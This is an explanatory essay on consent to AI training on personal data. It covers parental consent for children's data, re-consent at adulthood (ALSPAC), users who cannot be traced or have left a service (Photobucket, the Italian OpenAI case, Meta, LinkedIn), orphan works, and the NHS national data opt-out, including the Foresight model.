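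Australia may go further than the United States. The OAIC's *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026), which the country's privacy regulator published as a draft in March, would let children consent for themselves from 15. For younger children, a company would have to ask a parent for consent, take reasonable steps to confirm that the person has parental responsibility, and explain the decision to the child in suitable language. The company could not ask for consent to several uses in one question, so it would have to ask separately about AI training, even if it trained its own model. Consent would last at most 12 months.

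These terms could still change. The OAIC must register the final code by 10 December 2026, according to its *Children's Online Privacy Code* page, and the text was still outstanding at the start of the month. The code may also take effect some time after registration, according to *OAIC consults on new Children's Online Privacy Code*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons.

| Country | A parent decides below age | When a company must ask | How long the consent lasts |
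|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | Before it collects data online from the child | Until the parent withdraws it |
| EU | 16, or as low as 13 | Only if it relies on consent | Until the parent or child withdraws it |
| India | 18 | Before almost any use | Until the parent withdraws it |
| Brazil | 12 | Only if it relies on consent | Until the parent withdraws it |
| Australia (draft) | 15 | Before it uses the data for a new purpose | At most 12 months |

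An expiry date on consent protects children whose parents have forgotten what they agreed to, because the company has to stop or ask again. It does much less once a model has been trained on the child's data. If consent lasts a year, a developer could train on a girl's messages in the eleventh month and keep the model after the consent expires.

### What parents are entitled to decide

The usual argument for parental authority is that young children cannot weigh such decisions, and that parents know them best and normally care about them most. This argument justifies parental authority only for as long as the child needs it. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child accordingly calls for parental guidance that fits the child's "evolving capacities", and gives children who can form a view the right to express it and have it taken seriously. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's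 *Children's privacy code* (2026) lists evolving capacity among its basic principles.

A fixed age is a poor measure of capacity. The NHS in England lets children set their own data opt-out at 13, while a 17-year-old in India still needs a parent's consent. For the years in between, medical researchers often ask for both the parent's consent and the child's own agreement, called assent. Assent is not legally sufficient by itself. But under American research regulations, a child who merely fails to object has not assented, whereas an opt-out treats failure to object as permission.

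Assent to AI training would be harder to obtain honestly. A nine-year-old can probably understand that a computer will learn from her drawings. She may not understand that nobody will be able to take them out again, or why she might mind when she is 20. It is easier to respect her refusal than to rely on her agreement, because she can still change her mind after refusing.

Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that children have some rights in trust. They cannot exercise these rights yet, but adults can violate them in advance by closing off the choice. A baby can't walk, for example, but someone who cripples her now violates her later right to walk where she likes. A mother who lets a developer train on videos of her daughter likewise takes away a decision that her daughter could have made at 18. If the mother refuses and keeps the videos, her daughter can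 still offer them to a developer as an adult.

Parents cannot keep every option open. A girl who spends her Saturdays practising the violin will not become a footballer, and parents rightly agree to irreversible operations that their children need. One of Feinberg's main cases was Amish parents who took their children out of school at about 14, which restricts a life far more than a few videos in a training set. His argument is strongest when the data reveal something lasting, such as a face or a diagnosis, and the child gets little in return. In those cases, it supports waiting until the child can decide.

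### When the parent posted the picture

Parental consent is meant to let a parent protect the child from the company. This protection fails when the parent supplied the data. COPPA covers only information that a service collects online from children, so it does not apply to a mother's post about her toddler.

The Indian act may make such posts easier to use. It exempts personal data that the person concerned has made public, and for a child, its definition of that person includes the parents. A father who posts his daughter's photograph publicly may therefore remove it from the act's protection, including the requirement to get his consent.

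If a developer does ask the father for consent, saying no may mean admitting that he should not have posted the picture. If the account earns money, he also has a financial reason to agree. Ruby Franke, a mother in Utah, filmed her six children for a YouTube channel with more than two million subscribers, and in 2023 pleaded guilty to child abuse. Her daughter Shari campaigned for a change in the law. Since 2025, Utah has required parents who earn money from videos of their children to set some aside for them, and has let people who appeared in such videos as minors seek to have the videos removed once they are adults.

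Most parents who post pictures are nothing like Franke, and many would refuse AI training if someone asked them. Two parents may also disagree with each other. A 2024 French law lets a judge forbid one parent from posting about a child without the other's agreement, but a case reaches court only if one of them objects.

The Australian draft addresses the conflict more directly. It would let children under 15 consent by themselves when they seek legal or health-related help concerning a parent. It would also cover family photo-sharing apps, and require companies to use a child's data only in ways consistent with her best interests, even if her parent has agreed. But the company would be the first to judge what those interests are, and its conflict of interest is at least as serious as the parent's.

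### What happened when ALSPAC asked again

In guidelines from 2020, the EU's data protection authorities state that a parent's consent remains valid when the child reaches the age of digital consent, unless the child changes or withdraws it. The consent therefore continues even if the child doesn't know about it. The alternative is re-consent, which means asking for consent again, this time from the child.

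The Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children (ALSPAC) has used parental consent on a large scale. The study concerned research records, not AI training, but its participants were in much the same position as a child whose parents agreed to training. ALSPAC recruited women in and around Bristol who were due to give birth between April 1991 and December 1992, and has followed their children ever since. The children gave assent from the age of nine, and parental consent was mandatory until they were 16.

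ALSPAC already treated parents' silence as permission while the children were young. Between 1998 and 2000, staff asked the adults who brought seven-year-olds to a clinic whether the study could use the children's school and medical records. Only 7,843 of the 13,146 children then enrolled from the original recruitment came. *The types of school attended by the ALSPAC children* (Tohidinik, Mumme and Golding, 2025) reports that in 2003 the study's ethics committee decided ALSPAC could use children's records without written consent unless their parents had objected. ALSPAC received 15 objections.

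When the children turned 18, ALSPAC invited them to enrol in their own right and asked for access to their official records, including any criminal convictions. *The potential for linking cohort participants to official criminal records* (Boyd, Teyhan and colleagues, 2022) describes two rounds of requests. In 2011, ALSPAC wrote to 7,790 people and promised to use their records only if they agreed. It later sent new forms to 4,708 of those who had not replied, along with several hundred others. This time it would use their records unless they refused, so it treated the silence of people who ignored both letters first as refusal and then as agreement.

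By September 2019, ALSPAC had asked 13,239 people for permission to use their criminal records. 38 per cent had agreed, 4 per cent had refused and 58 per cent had not responded. ALSPAC treated the non-responders as having given permission. In a 2013 pilot, it made exceptions for people who it knew had never received the letter and people who lacked the capacity to consent. For school records, it also removed the data of anyone it had not sent a form.

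More persuasive letters would not have solved the problem. *Professionally designed information materials and telephone reminders improved consent response rates* (Boyd, Tilling and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial with 1,950 young adults who had recently taken part in the study. Even in this unusually committed group, only 41 per cent returned the form. Reminders by phone, text or email raised the response by about six percentage points compared with a postcard. A professionally designed pack raised it by about three, but that difference could have been chance. Neither seemed to change what people decided.

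ALSPAC had a good scientific reason to include the non-responders. In the 2013 pilot, 22 per cent of those who had agreed had a mother with a degree, compared with 7 per cent of the non-responders. Among those who had answered a questionnaire at 17, the non-responders were about three times as likely as those who had agreed to report a police caution. A study of crime based only on those who agreed would have missed many of the people it was meant to study.

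Most people did not answer, so the low number of refusals is weaker evidence that participants found the use acceptable than Boyd and colleagues suggest. Among those who gave a clear answer about their criminal records, roughly one in twelve refused. If the non-responders felt the same way, more than 600 of them would have said no.

Using their records without an answer is still easier to defend than training AI on their data without one would be. ALSPAC had followed these people since birth, wrote to them individually, and did not treat an undelivered letter as permission. In the pilot, it received the criminal records in a form that it could not link to particular participants. It could also remove someone's data from later releases. A developer that scraped their childhood photographs could do few of these things.

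### What a grown child can erase

Lena, the girl in the kindergarten's picture, turns 18 in 2034. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, she can have her data erased if she withdraws the consent it depends on, or if an online service collected it from her on the basis of consent when she was a child. According to the recitals, someone who consented as a child may not have understood the risks, and can still use this right as an adult. Researchers can refuse if erasure would seriously impair their work.

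Withdrawing consent affects only future use of the data. If Lena withdraws the consent to AI training that her parents validly gave in 2027, the developer has to delete her files and leave them out of its next model, but the earlier training remains lawful. She has a stronger claim regarding the existing model if it can still reproduce her data. In the United States, COPPA gives parents the right to have their child's data deleted, but that right does not pass to the child when they grow up.

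Regulators can sometimes make a company destroy a model, which an individual's request rarely does. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers settled a case with the FTC over Kurbo, a diet app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. It had to delete the data and any algorithms built with them. But the FTC obtained this order because the parents had not consented. If they had, the company would probably have kept its algorithms, and the children could not have changed that at 18. So a parent's consent can leave a child with less power over a model than she would have had without it.

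### Does ACCEPT-AI settle the matter?

In *Recommendations for the use of pediatric data in artificial intelligence*, medical researchers Muralidharan, Burgart and colleagues (2023) propose ACCEPT-AI, a framework for handling children's data. Its six parts cover age, communication, consent and assent, equity, data protection and technical matters. Under the framework, researchers should record who consented and how, obtain assent from children who are mature enough, and record their age at the time. For a child in state custody, they have to establish who is legally entitled to decide. They should also state whether a model was trained on data from children, adults or both, because a model trained on adults' data may work badly for children.

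The framework illustrates the difficulty of removing data with the example of a model that assesses malformed blood vessels in children's faces from identifiable photographs. Families should learn before they enrol whether they can withdraw the photographs later, and that removing them may be impossible after training.

This warning is honest, but it does not settle the problem of re-consent, because it goes mainly to the parents, and the child it matters to most may be two years old. ACCEPT-AI has no step for asking the child again at 18. Muralidharan and colleagues present it as broad guidance that has not yet gone through a formal expert consensus process. A later review, *Pediatric Cardiology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as one possible approach.

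A re-consent step would not be hard to add. Researchers who already record a child's age and which adult consented for her could also record when she will turn 18 and how to reach her. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* recommends letting families change their permissions over time, and the child could take control of these as she matures. When training is not urgent, researchers could leave out identifiable pictures of her until she has answered. But researchers cannot always wait 18 years to train a model for a childhood disease, and children's medical data are already scarce. They could instead train now and promise to leave her out of later versions unless she agrees. ALSPAC's response rates suggest that those versions would lose more than half of the participants.

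Even this would cover only studies that enrol children directly. Developers also train on old hospital records. Institutional review and data-use agreements typically govern the reuse of de-identified records, according to *The pediatric AI readiness framework*. Removing a child's name protects her privacy, but it can also leave the developer unable to find her at 18 and ask for her consent.

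## What happens to people who have left a service or cannot be traced?

Most old websites may have no way to ask their adult users whether they want their old photographs in a training set, even though these users could decide for themselves. Researchers have the same problem when they lose touch with a child before she turns 18.

### Why notices fail

Companies usually announce a new use of data by email or inside their app, but only people who still open the app see a message there. Email addresses stop working when people leave a university, an employer or an internet provider. Some providers also give old addresses to new customers, as Yahoo began doing in 2013, so a notice about a former user's photographs could reach a stranger. Even if the notice reaches the former user, they may take it for junk because it comes from a site they haven't used in years.

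Other people never gave the data holder an address. Some appear only in posts or pictures on other people's accounts. Others wrote on a site that a crawler copied and have never dealt with the developer. To notify every Anna Kowalska in a scraped dataset, a developer would have to work out which Anna Kowalska each page is about and then find her current address. That could intrude on her privacy more than the training does. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation therefore need not collect extra information to identify people just to comply with the regulation.

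### The duty to inform and its exception

Under Article 13 of the GDPR, an organisation that collects data directly from a person must tell her what it will do with the data, and tell her again before using the data for a new purpose. The article's only exception is for people who already have the information. A social network therefore cannot skip notifying a user just because she has been away for years, although the GDPR has no rule on what the network should do if its email to her bounces.

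Article 14 covers data from any other source, including everything a crawler copies. The organisation must tell people who it is, what data it holds, where it got them, why it is using them and what rights people have, normally within a month. Article 14(5)(b) lifts this duty where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The organisation must then protect people's interests in other ways, including by making the information public. A recital lists three things to consider: the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards the organisation has adopted.

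In guidelines revised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party gave the example of historians who obtain a fifty-year-old dataset on 20,000 people, with no contact details. The historians need not trace each person. But the Working Party warned organisations outside research, archiving and statistics not to rely on this exception routinely.

Poland's regulator took the same strict line in 2019 against Bisnode, a company that had copied the details of millions of self-employed people from public registers. Bisnode emailed the roughly 90,000 people whose email addresses it had, and more than 12,000 of them objected, so a notice that arrives can make a difference. For everyone else it only put a notice on its website, arguing that letters would cost too much. The regulator fined it about €220,000 because it had postal addresses or phone numbers for many of these people but had not contacted them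 directly. A Warsaw court later upheld the duty to notify people who were still in business, but annulled the fine and the part of the decision about people who had closed their businesses.

Regulators have been more lenient about scraped training data. In May 2024, the EU data protection authorities' ChatGPT taskforce wrote that developers usually cannot inform each person whose data they scrape, and that the exception could apply if developers meet all its conditions. This is realistic, but it favours large-scale scraping, because a developer that copies ten million blogs may not have to write to any of the bloggers, while one that copies ten can be expected to write to them all. The larger developer still has to protect these people in other ways. A notice on its website will mostly reach people who were already looking for one, so filtering out personal details before training would do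 more for everyone else.

### Italy orders a public campaign

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The authority's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out what the company had to do before the authority would lift the ban and soon afterwards. OpenAI had to publish a notice about training and offer a way to object, both for users and for people who had never used ChatGPT. By 15 May it also had to run a campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, telling people that OpenAI had probably collected their data for training and that they could ask for erasure.

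A campaign like this doesn't need anyone's address. It could reach a retired teacher whose name is on an old school website if she watches the news, but she would still have to go online and fill in the form.

The authority's later decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), describes what OpenAI did. On 15 May, *La Repubblica* published an interview with Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, in its business supplement. OpenAI bought space in that day's print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, put up a page on its website and proposed making a video with the authority. The authority objected that it had not agreed to any of this, and asked for a campaign that could reach the people whose data OpenAI had probably used. OpenAI then offered television and radio messages. In June the authority said the newspaper and television plans were below expectations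 and refused to let the campaign use its logo.

OpenAI also argued that it had been informing non-users since 2016 through more than 170 posts, research papers and other publications. These included the technical paper on GPT-3, which few people in the training data are likely to have read.

In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a second campaign, this time lasting six months. The campaign was meant to explain the collection of data from both users and non-users, according to Mondaq's *Data privacy violation OpenAI/ChatGPT to pay a fine of 15 million euros*. OpenAI never had to run it, because its appeal automatically suspended the order and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision in March 2026. The judge held that the Italian authority should have handed the case to Ireland once the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February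 2024, while the Italian proceedings were still open.

OpenAI had also argued that the authority misapplied the exception in Article 14(5). The court did not rule on this argument, so it did not settle how much effort a developer owes to people it cannot contact. Legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, cited in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, note that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law.

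### Photobucket writes to its old users

Photobucket, an American photo-hosting site, at least had email addresses for the people it wanted to reach. At its peak it held over 13 billion pictures for more than 100 million members, according to the plaintiffs' complaint, as summarised in Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed*. The law professor Eric Goldman writes in his blog post *Photobucket’s Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails* that the site raised its hosting fees in 2017 and most users left, but it kept their photographs.

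By April 2024 Photobucket was discussing licences with AI developers, according to PetaPixel's *Photobucket Sued for Licensing Billions of Users’ Images to Train AI* (2024). Its chief executive, Ted Leonard, told Reuters that he had discussed prices from five cents to a dollar per photograph. At five cents each, a single licence for 13 billion photographs would bring in $650 million.

In the spring and summer of 2024, Photobucket emailed its long-inactive users to ask whether they wanted to keep or delete their accounts. Anyone who clicked on a link, even the one to delete the account, first had to go through new terms of service that allowed the company to derive biometric information, such as face measurements, from users' photographs. Photobucket claimed the right to sell or lease this information if a user did not opt out within 45 days of 22 July 2024, so someone who never saw the email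 would agree by doing nothing.

Four people brought a class action against Photobucket in Colorado in December 2024. The lead plaintiff, Mac Pierce, called the company's method "negative option" consent, Courthouse News reports. Some outlets, including PetaPixel, reported that the company had already trained AI on the pictures or licensed them. In its motion to dismiss, Photobucket (2025) denies having licensed any images for biometric analysis or AI image generation, and says it has no intention of doing so. It also says the plaintiffs concede in their amended complaint that there was no licence.

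On 10 March 2026 Judge Philip Brimmer ruled on which of the four people had accepted the 2024 terms, which included a clause sending disputes to private arbitration. His ruling on each person depended on the old terms that person had agreed to.

| Plaintiff | Last use of the site | What the old terms said | Bound by the new terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Pierce | 2014 | Continued use means accepting changes | No |
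| Valerie Cumming | 2013 at the latest | Using the site after a change means accepting it | No |
| Niki Hughes | 2011 at the latest | Users should check the site periodically for changes | Yes |
| Sean Hughes | Never had an account | Nothing | No |

The judge thought a reasonable person would not regard leaving photographs on a site for ten years as continuing to use it. But he held that Niki Hughes should still have been checking for new terms 13 years after she stopped using the site. Goldman cannot find a convincing difference between her and Pierce, since his terms also included an instruction to review them regularly. Hughes admitted receiving emails about the changes, which would have been a better reason to treat her differently. It is unrealistic to expect people to keep reading the terms of sites they have abandoned.

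Sean Hughes appears in photographs that Niki Hughes uploaded to Photobucket. Under the ruling, he can still sue, but he was never on Photobucket's mailing list, and most people in his position will not find out that they have a reason to sue.

The judge also ruled that the plaintiffs could not claim damages, only remedies such as an order against the planned use. He then paused the whole case until Niki Hughes's arbitration is over, although one of her claims falls outside the arbitration. No court has decided whether the plan was lawful. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, still listed the case on 31 August 2026.

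For absent users, the loss of damages may matter less than it seems. An order that stopped the licensing in time would protect people who never hear of the lawsuit, whereas they would have to be found before they could receive a payment.

### How other companies treat silence

In Europe, Meta and LinkedIn both rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis and train on old public posts unless the user objects. Meta started in May 2025 and LinkedIn in November. The Dutch data protection authority urged LinkedIn's members to opt out and warned that the data went back to 2003. Both companies include the public posts of abandoned accounts by default. LinkedIn's opt-out is a setting inside the account, so a member who has lost her password has to recover the account before she can opt out.

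Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI in 2024 without offering a setting to opt out. Deleting a Reddit account removes the username from the posts but leaves the posts online, and the user can no longer log in to delete them. Users who want their posts removed have to delete them before deleting the account, which many people who left years ago probably did not know.

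Anthropic's 2025 terms on training applied only to new or resumed chats, so they did not cover inactive users. To keep using Claude after 8 October 2025, users had to choose whether to allow training. The switch was already set to allow it, so a hurried user could agree by accident, a risk that inactive users did not face.

| Company | Data it wanted to use | Inactive users who said nothing |
|---|---|---|
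| Meta (EU, 2025) | Public posts, including old ones | Included |
| LinkedIn (EU, 2025) | Profiles and public posts, including old ones | Included |
| Reddit (2024) | Public posts | Included, even if they had deleted their accounts |
| Photobucket (2024 plan) | Stored photographs | Included after 45 days |
| Anthropic (2025) | New or resumed chats | Left out |

A company can leave out users who don't respond by training only on new data, or by waiting for each user's answer before it uses their old data. It can also delete inactive accounts. Google deletes personal accounts after two years of inactivity, and in 2022 the CNIL fined the chat service Discord €800,000, partly for keeping about 2.5 million French accounts that had been idle for more than three years. But people sometimes come back to old accounts for their photographs, and deletion can prevent them from recovering them.

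A gentler rule would let companies keep old accounts but require them to treat a long absence as a refusal to have the user's data used for training. Companies would need to know when each user last logged in. Goldman notes that Photobucket could not establish this for the plaintiffs who sued it. If the record is missing, the company should have to assume that the user has left, because otherwise it would benefit from keeping poor records.

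### Moving to another country

People can also lose access to an objection form by emigrating. In 2024, Meta told an Australian Senate inquiry that it trained on adults' public posts going back to 2007 and did not offer Australians the opt-out it offered Europeans. A nurse who posted publicly on Facebook for ten years in Dublin and then moved to Sydney would still have those posts on her account, but she would be living in a country where Meta offered no form.

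Her legal right may outlast the form. If an organisation has a base in the EU, the GDPR applies to data it uses in the context of its activities there, wherever the person lives. If it has no EU base, the GDPR covers people who are in the EU when the organisation offers them services or monitors their behaviour. Since Meta has an Irish subsidiary, the nurse could argue that her Dublin posts are still protected. Meta might answer that its American company runs her account now. She could complain to the Irish regulator, but few people would go to that trouble over old holiday pictures.

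The Italian authority required OpenAI to offer its objection tool "at least" to people connecting from Italy. This minimum covered a tourist in Rome but not someone who had emigrated to Argentina, even if every page about them was on an Italian website.

From September 2024 until November 2025, LinkedIn trained AI on American members' data by default but excluded members in the EU. Someone who moved from Berlin to New York during that period could go from being excluded to being included without ever making a decision about AI.

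A Californian can tell a company not to sell her personal information, but she loses that right if she settles in a state without a similar law. Patients who leave England can have a similar problem with their health records. Companies could avoid most of these problems by continuing to apply the stricter rule to data they collected under it, and by honouring objections people made before they moved.

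### Orphan works

An orphan work is a work still in copyright whose owner nobody can identify or find. Many old photographs and pseudonymous forum posts are orphans. In Britain, anyone who has searched diligently for the owner can buy a licence from the government, which holds the fee for eight years in case the owner turns up. A museum can manage this for a few dozen photographs, but a developer training on forty million has no realistic way to search for every owner.

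Extended collective licensing makes it unnecessary to trace every author. A collecting society that represents many authors negotiates a licence, and the law extends it to authors who never joined. The Nordic countries developed the idea in the early 1960s. Since 2019, EU law has let any member state adopt it if non-members get equal treatment and can opt out. The society must publicise the licence beforehand, but need not inform each owner. An untraceable author is therefore in much the same position as an inactive Facebook user, although she is owed money for the use of her work.

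A collective licence improves on the EU's data-mining rule, under which developers pay nothing unless the owner has reserved the rights. An owner who has forgotten the work will not reserve them, but a collective licence would at least produce a payment.

It is doubtful that the payment would ever reach her. Under EU rules, a society that has tried and failed to find an owner can generally treat the money as undistributable after three years, and its members decide what to do with it. The people who run the search therefore benefit when it fails. The 2008 settlement between Google and American authors and publishers over scanned books had the same flaw, because some of the money for unclaimed books would have gone to the owners who did come forward. A revised version put an independent trustee in charge of unclaimed works and directed leftover money to charity. A judge still rejected it in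 2011, partly because he thought Congress should decide who looks after books whose owners cannot be found.

Spain's government proposed extended collective licences for AI training in November 2024 and dropped the plan two months later, after protests from writers and artists. Many objected that the licences would cover their work unless they opted out. Authors who couldn't be found took no part in the protests, and some might have preferred a small payment to none.

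Most of these people would be owed very little. At Photobucket's lowest price, someone with 300 photographs would be owed $15, which is less than it would cost to trace her. A trustee could pool such sums to find the owners of more valuable works, but her money would then pay to search for somebody else. The licence would cover only her copyright, so the people in her photographs would receive nothing from it, and the developer would still need a legal ground to use their data.

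## How does the NHS national data opt-out treat people who cannot use it?

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has run the national data opt-out since May 2018. It is an opt-out registry, a central list of people who have refused a use of their data, which organisations must check before that use. The registry identifies people by their NHS numbers, which nearly everyone the NHS in England has treated has. A patient needs to refuse only once, and hospitals, GP practices and other health bodies throughout England must comply. Unlike most company opt-outs, the national data opt-out also has written rules for young children, adults who lack capacity and the dead.

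### One question, one number

Patients first prove who they are. They then read that their confidential information can help to improve services and find cures, and accept or reject one statement: "I allow my confidential patient information to be used for research and planning" (NHS England, *Setting an opt-out*). The wording, which NHS England tested with the public, does not mention AI or companies. Patients cannot refuse AI training while allowing a cancer study.

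NHS England stores each patient's opt-out choice on its central computer system, the Spine, under their NHS number. Before a hospital releases records for a purpose the opt-out covers, it sends the patients' NHS numbers to a checking service, which returns the list without those who have opted out. The hospital must then remove the whole record of anyone who has opted out, not just the name.

Because the check happens before records are released, a developer who trains on them never receives anything about the patients who refused, and nobody has to remove those patients' data from the model later. But the registry cannot recall records that a hospital released before the patient refused.

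### Who may answer for whom

Children can set or change an opt-out themselves from the age of 13. Nobody tests whether they understand it, although a doctor might assess the same child's competence before letting her decide about treatment. NHS England's *Appendix 3* explains that the age comes from British data protection law, which lets children consent to online services at 13. NHS England considered this the closest rule, although the opt-out isn't that kind of service.

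A parent or guardian can opt out for a child under 13 by sending a form by email or post. One form covers up to six children. A 12-year-old who objects has to persuade a parent or guardian to send it. The parent's choice stays in force after the child turns 13 unless the child changes it, and the rules don't require anyone to tell the child about it. If the parent did nothing, hospitals may have released the child's records for years before they were old enough to opt out.

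Adults who lack capacity depend on someone with formal legal power over their affairs to opt out for them. This can be a court-appointed deputy or an attorney, whom the person chose in advance under a lasting power of attorney. The attorney's power can cover either health or money and property. NHS England wanted as many people as possible to be able to opt out, but limited proxies to deputies and attorneys to prevent misuse.

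The restriction excludes many of the people who know the patient best. A man who has cared for his wife through ten years of dementia cannot opt her out if she did not make him her attorney before she lost capacity. Somebody with a severe learning disability may never have been able to appoint anyone. A relative can apply to the Court of Protection to become a deputy, but few would do that just to submit this form.

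Most 14-year-olds can use the app to make their own choice, but the guidance is unclear about whether parents can choose for a teenager who lacks capacity. One passage lets people with parental responsibility act for anyone who cannot decide, but another restricts the parents' form to children under 13.

An opt-out continues after the patient's death. This goes beyond data protection law, because the registry protects confidential patient information, which includes information about the dead. But after a patient dies, nobody, including an executor or widow, can set a new opt-out unless the patient asked for one in a will. This rule prevents relatives from hiding a record for their own reasons, but it also excludes any wish the patient expressed elsewhere, such as in a letter or to a doctor.

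Patients who leave England keep their opt-outs. In an example from NHS England's *What are national data opt-outs?*, a woman moves to Wales and her opt-out stays in place until she withdraws it. The opt-out covers only information about care provided in England, so it does not apply to her new Welsh records.

### One family in Leeds

Suppose Ruth Marsh opted out in 2021 and sent in a form for her daughter Maya, who was then ten. Her son Tom was four. She meant to add him later and forgot. By December 2026 the family's positions are as follows:

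| Person | Situation | English records available for research and planning? | Who can change this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, 15 | Her mother opted her out at ten | No | Only Maya |
| Tom, 9 | Nobody has made a choice | Yes | His parents, until he is 13 |
| Joan, 81, Ruth's mother | Has dementia; Ruth is her attorney for money | Yes | Ruth |
| Kate, 34, Ruth's cousin | Has a severe learning disability and no deputy | Yes | Nobody, unless a court appoints a deputy |
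| Frank, Ruth's father | Died in 2020; his will does not mention his records | Yes | Nobody |
| Peter, Ruth's brother | Opted out in 2019 and moved to Cardiff in 2023 | No | Peter |

Maya may not know that she has opted out. If she wants her asthma records to help researchers, she first has to find out that they are not being used. Tom's mother forgot to opt him out, and the registry treats that as permission. Joan is fortunate that Ruth became her attorney in time to manage her pension, because the same document also gives Ruth power over her medical data.

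Frank used to say at dinner that his heart was nobody's business but his cardiologist's. On Boonin's view of harm after death, a strong wish like this counts even if it was never written down, but under the NHS rules it counts only if it is in the will. Hardly anyone thinks of hospital records when drafting a will, so this exception probably helps very few people.

### Uses that escape the opt-out

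Even Maya's and Peter's refusals do not cover many uses of their records. The opt-out never affects their own care. It also does not apply if a patient explicitly consents to a particular study, whether before or after opting out, if a law requires the disclosure, or if the NHS uses the records to deal with infectious diseases and other risks to public health.

Some national collections have separate rules. The opt-out does not apply to data that the National Disease Registration Service collects on cancer, rare diseases and congenital anomalies, according to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* (May 2026). Patients have to apply to that service separately to opt out. If Joan once had breast cancer, Ruth would need to know about this separate application as well as the national opt-out.

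The widest gap in the opt-out is that it does not cover anonymised data, which can no longer reasonably be traced to a person. NHS England counts some de-identified records as anonymised even though each still describes a single patient, as long as access controls, contracts and similar safeguards make the risk of identifying anyone remote. Researchers who train models on NHS data usually work with such records, so a patient's refusal has less effect as more of this work takes place inside secure systems.

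The opt-out matters most where researchers need identifiable records and cannot ask the patients for consent. Doctors owe patients a duty of confidence under English common law, and normally need consent to disclose such records for anything except care. Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows regulations that set this duty aside for medical purposes. Researchers apply to the Health Research Authority for this exemption, and other applicants apply to the health secretary. Before either decides, the Confidentiality Advisory Group, an independent panel that includes lay members, advises on the application.

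Applicants have to show that the project has a medical purpose and serves the public interest, and explain why they cannot practicably ask for consent or use less identifiable data. The panel expects them to inform patients publicly and offer a way to refuse, and it reviews approved projects every year. Research also needs an ethics committee's approval. Applicants often say that they cannot ask for consent because many of the patients have died or moved, so the panel regularly considers uses of data about people who cannot object.

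The national opt-out normally applies to projects approved in this way, although the panel can advise an exception. Rather oddly, this means Ruth's refusal normally applies to a project that an independent panel has examined, but not to one whose organisers treat the data as anonymised.

### Foresight

Foresight is an AI model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on the records of about 57 million people. They turned each patient's history into a sequence of codes for events such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, and trained the model to predict the next code, much as a language model predicts the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covers more than 10 billion events, of over 40,000 types, between November 2018 and December 2023. The researchers trained the model inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment,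 a closed computer system where approved researchers can analyse records but cannot take them away. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model.

Some of the data came from a collection of GP records the NHS assembled in 2020 for research on Covid-19. That collection left out patients who had registered a type 1 opt-out, an older refusal that stops identifiable records from leaving the GP practice for purposes other than care. ZME Science reported that hospital visits, vaccination records and national registries had no such protection. The national data opt-out did not apply at all. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical confidentiality, attributes this to the exception for the pandemic.

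So the form Ruth carefully filled in in 2021 did not keep her or Maya out of Foresight. A type 1 opt-out at their surgery would have excluded their GP records, but not the records of Maya's hospital stays for asthma. Frank's last admissions, in early 2020, and Joan's and Kate's appointments also fall within the period the data covers. In this case, being able to object gave people little extra protection.

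In the spring of 2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners complained that nobody had told them about the use of Covid data to train an AI model. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. The college's chair said that GPs, who are legally responsible for their patients' records, wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP (2025)).

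The pandemic exception covers Foresight only if Foresight was Covid research. The researchers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), note that the data were available only for research related to Covid-19. NHS England describes the project's purpose as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic, but its case study also lists uses beyond Covid among the team's aims. A model that predicts heart attacks and hospital admissions might well help researchers study the effects of Covid, but it would be just as useful if Covid had never happened. The exception therefore seems weakly justified for a project that began in 2023.

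medConfidential also objects to the way the project got its approval. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that organises access to health data, had an umbrella agreement for Covid studies, and a board at one of its centres approved individual projects under it. medConfidential found no sign in the published minutes that NHS England's independent advisers on data had considered Foresight beforehand. In June 2025 NHS England ended this arrangement and sent the pending projects to the advisers, who at first did not support most of them. NHS England's case study, by contrast, refers to "rigorous approval processes" involving members of the public.

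### Were the records still personal data?

The researchers said in a press release that personal information had been "stripped away" from the records (NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*). The NHS had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a pseudonym that still linked all the events in one person's history. medConfidential gives the example of a woman with three children. The dates she gave birth are almost certainly unique to her, and anyone who recognises them can read every other diagnosis under the same pseudonym.

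Under the ICO's guidance, pseudonymised data are still personal data. In its 2025 complaint, medConfidential wrote that NHS England considered the data in its secure system not to be personal, relying on the pseudonyms and contracts. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) claims that the health department, HDR UK, the researchers and the ICO all agreed that the data were personal.

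medConfidential has the better of this argument, though its example does not show that anybody identified a patient. NHS England can reasonably reply that only approved researchers had access and that nothing could leave the system without a check. These safeguards reduce the danger of a leak. They do nothing for a patient who simply does not want to contribute to an AI model, which is a wish that the opt-out could have respected.

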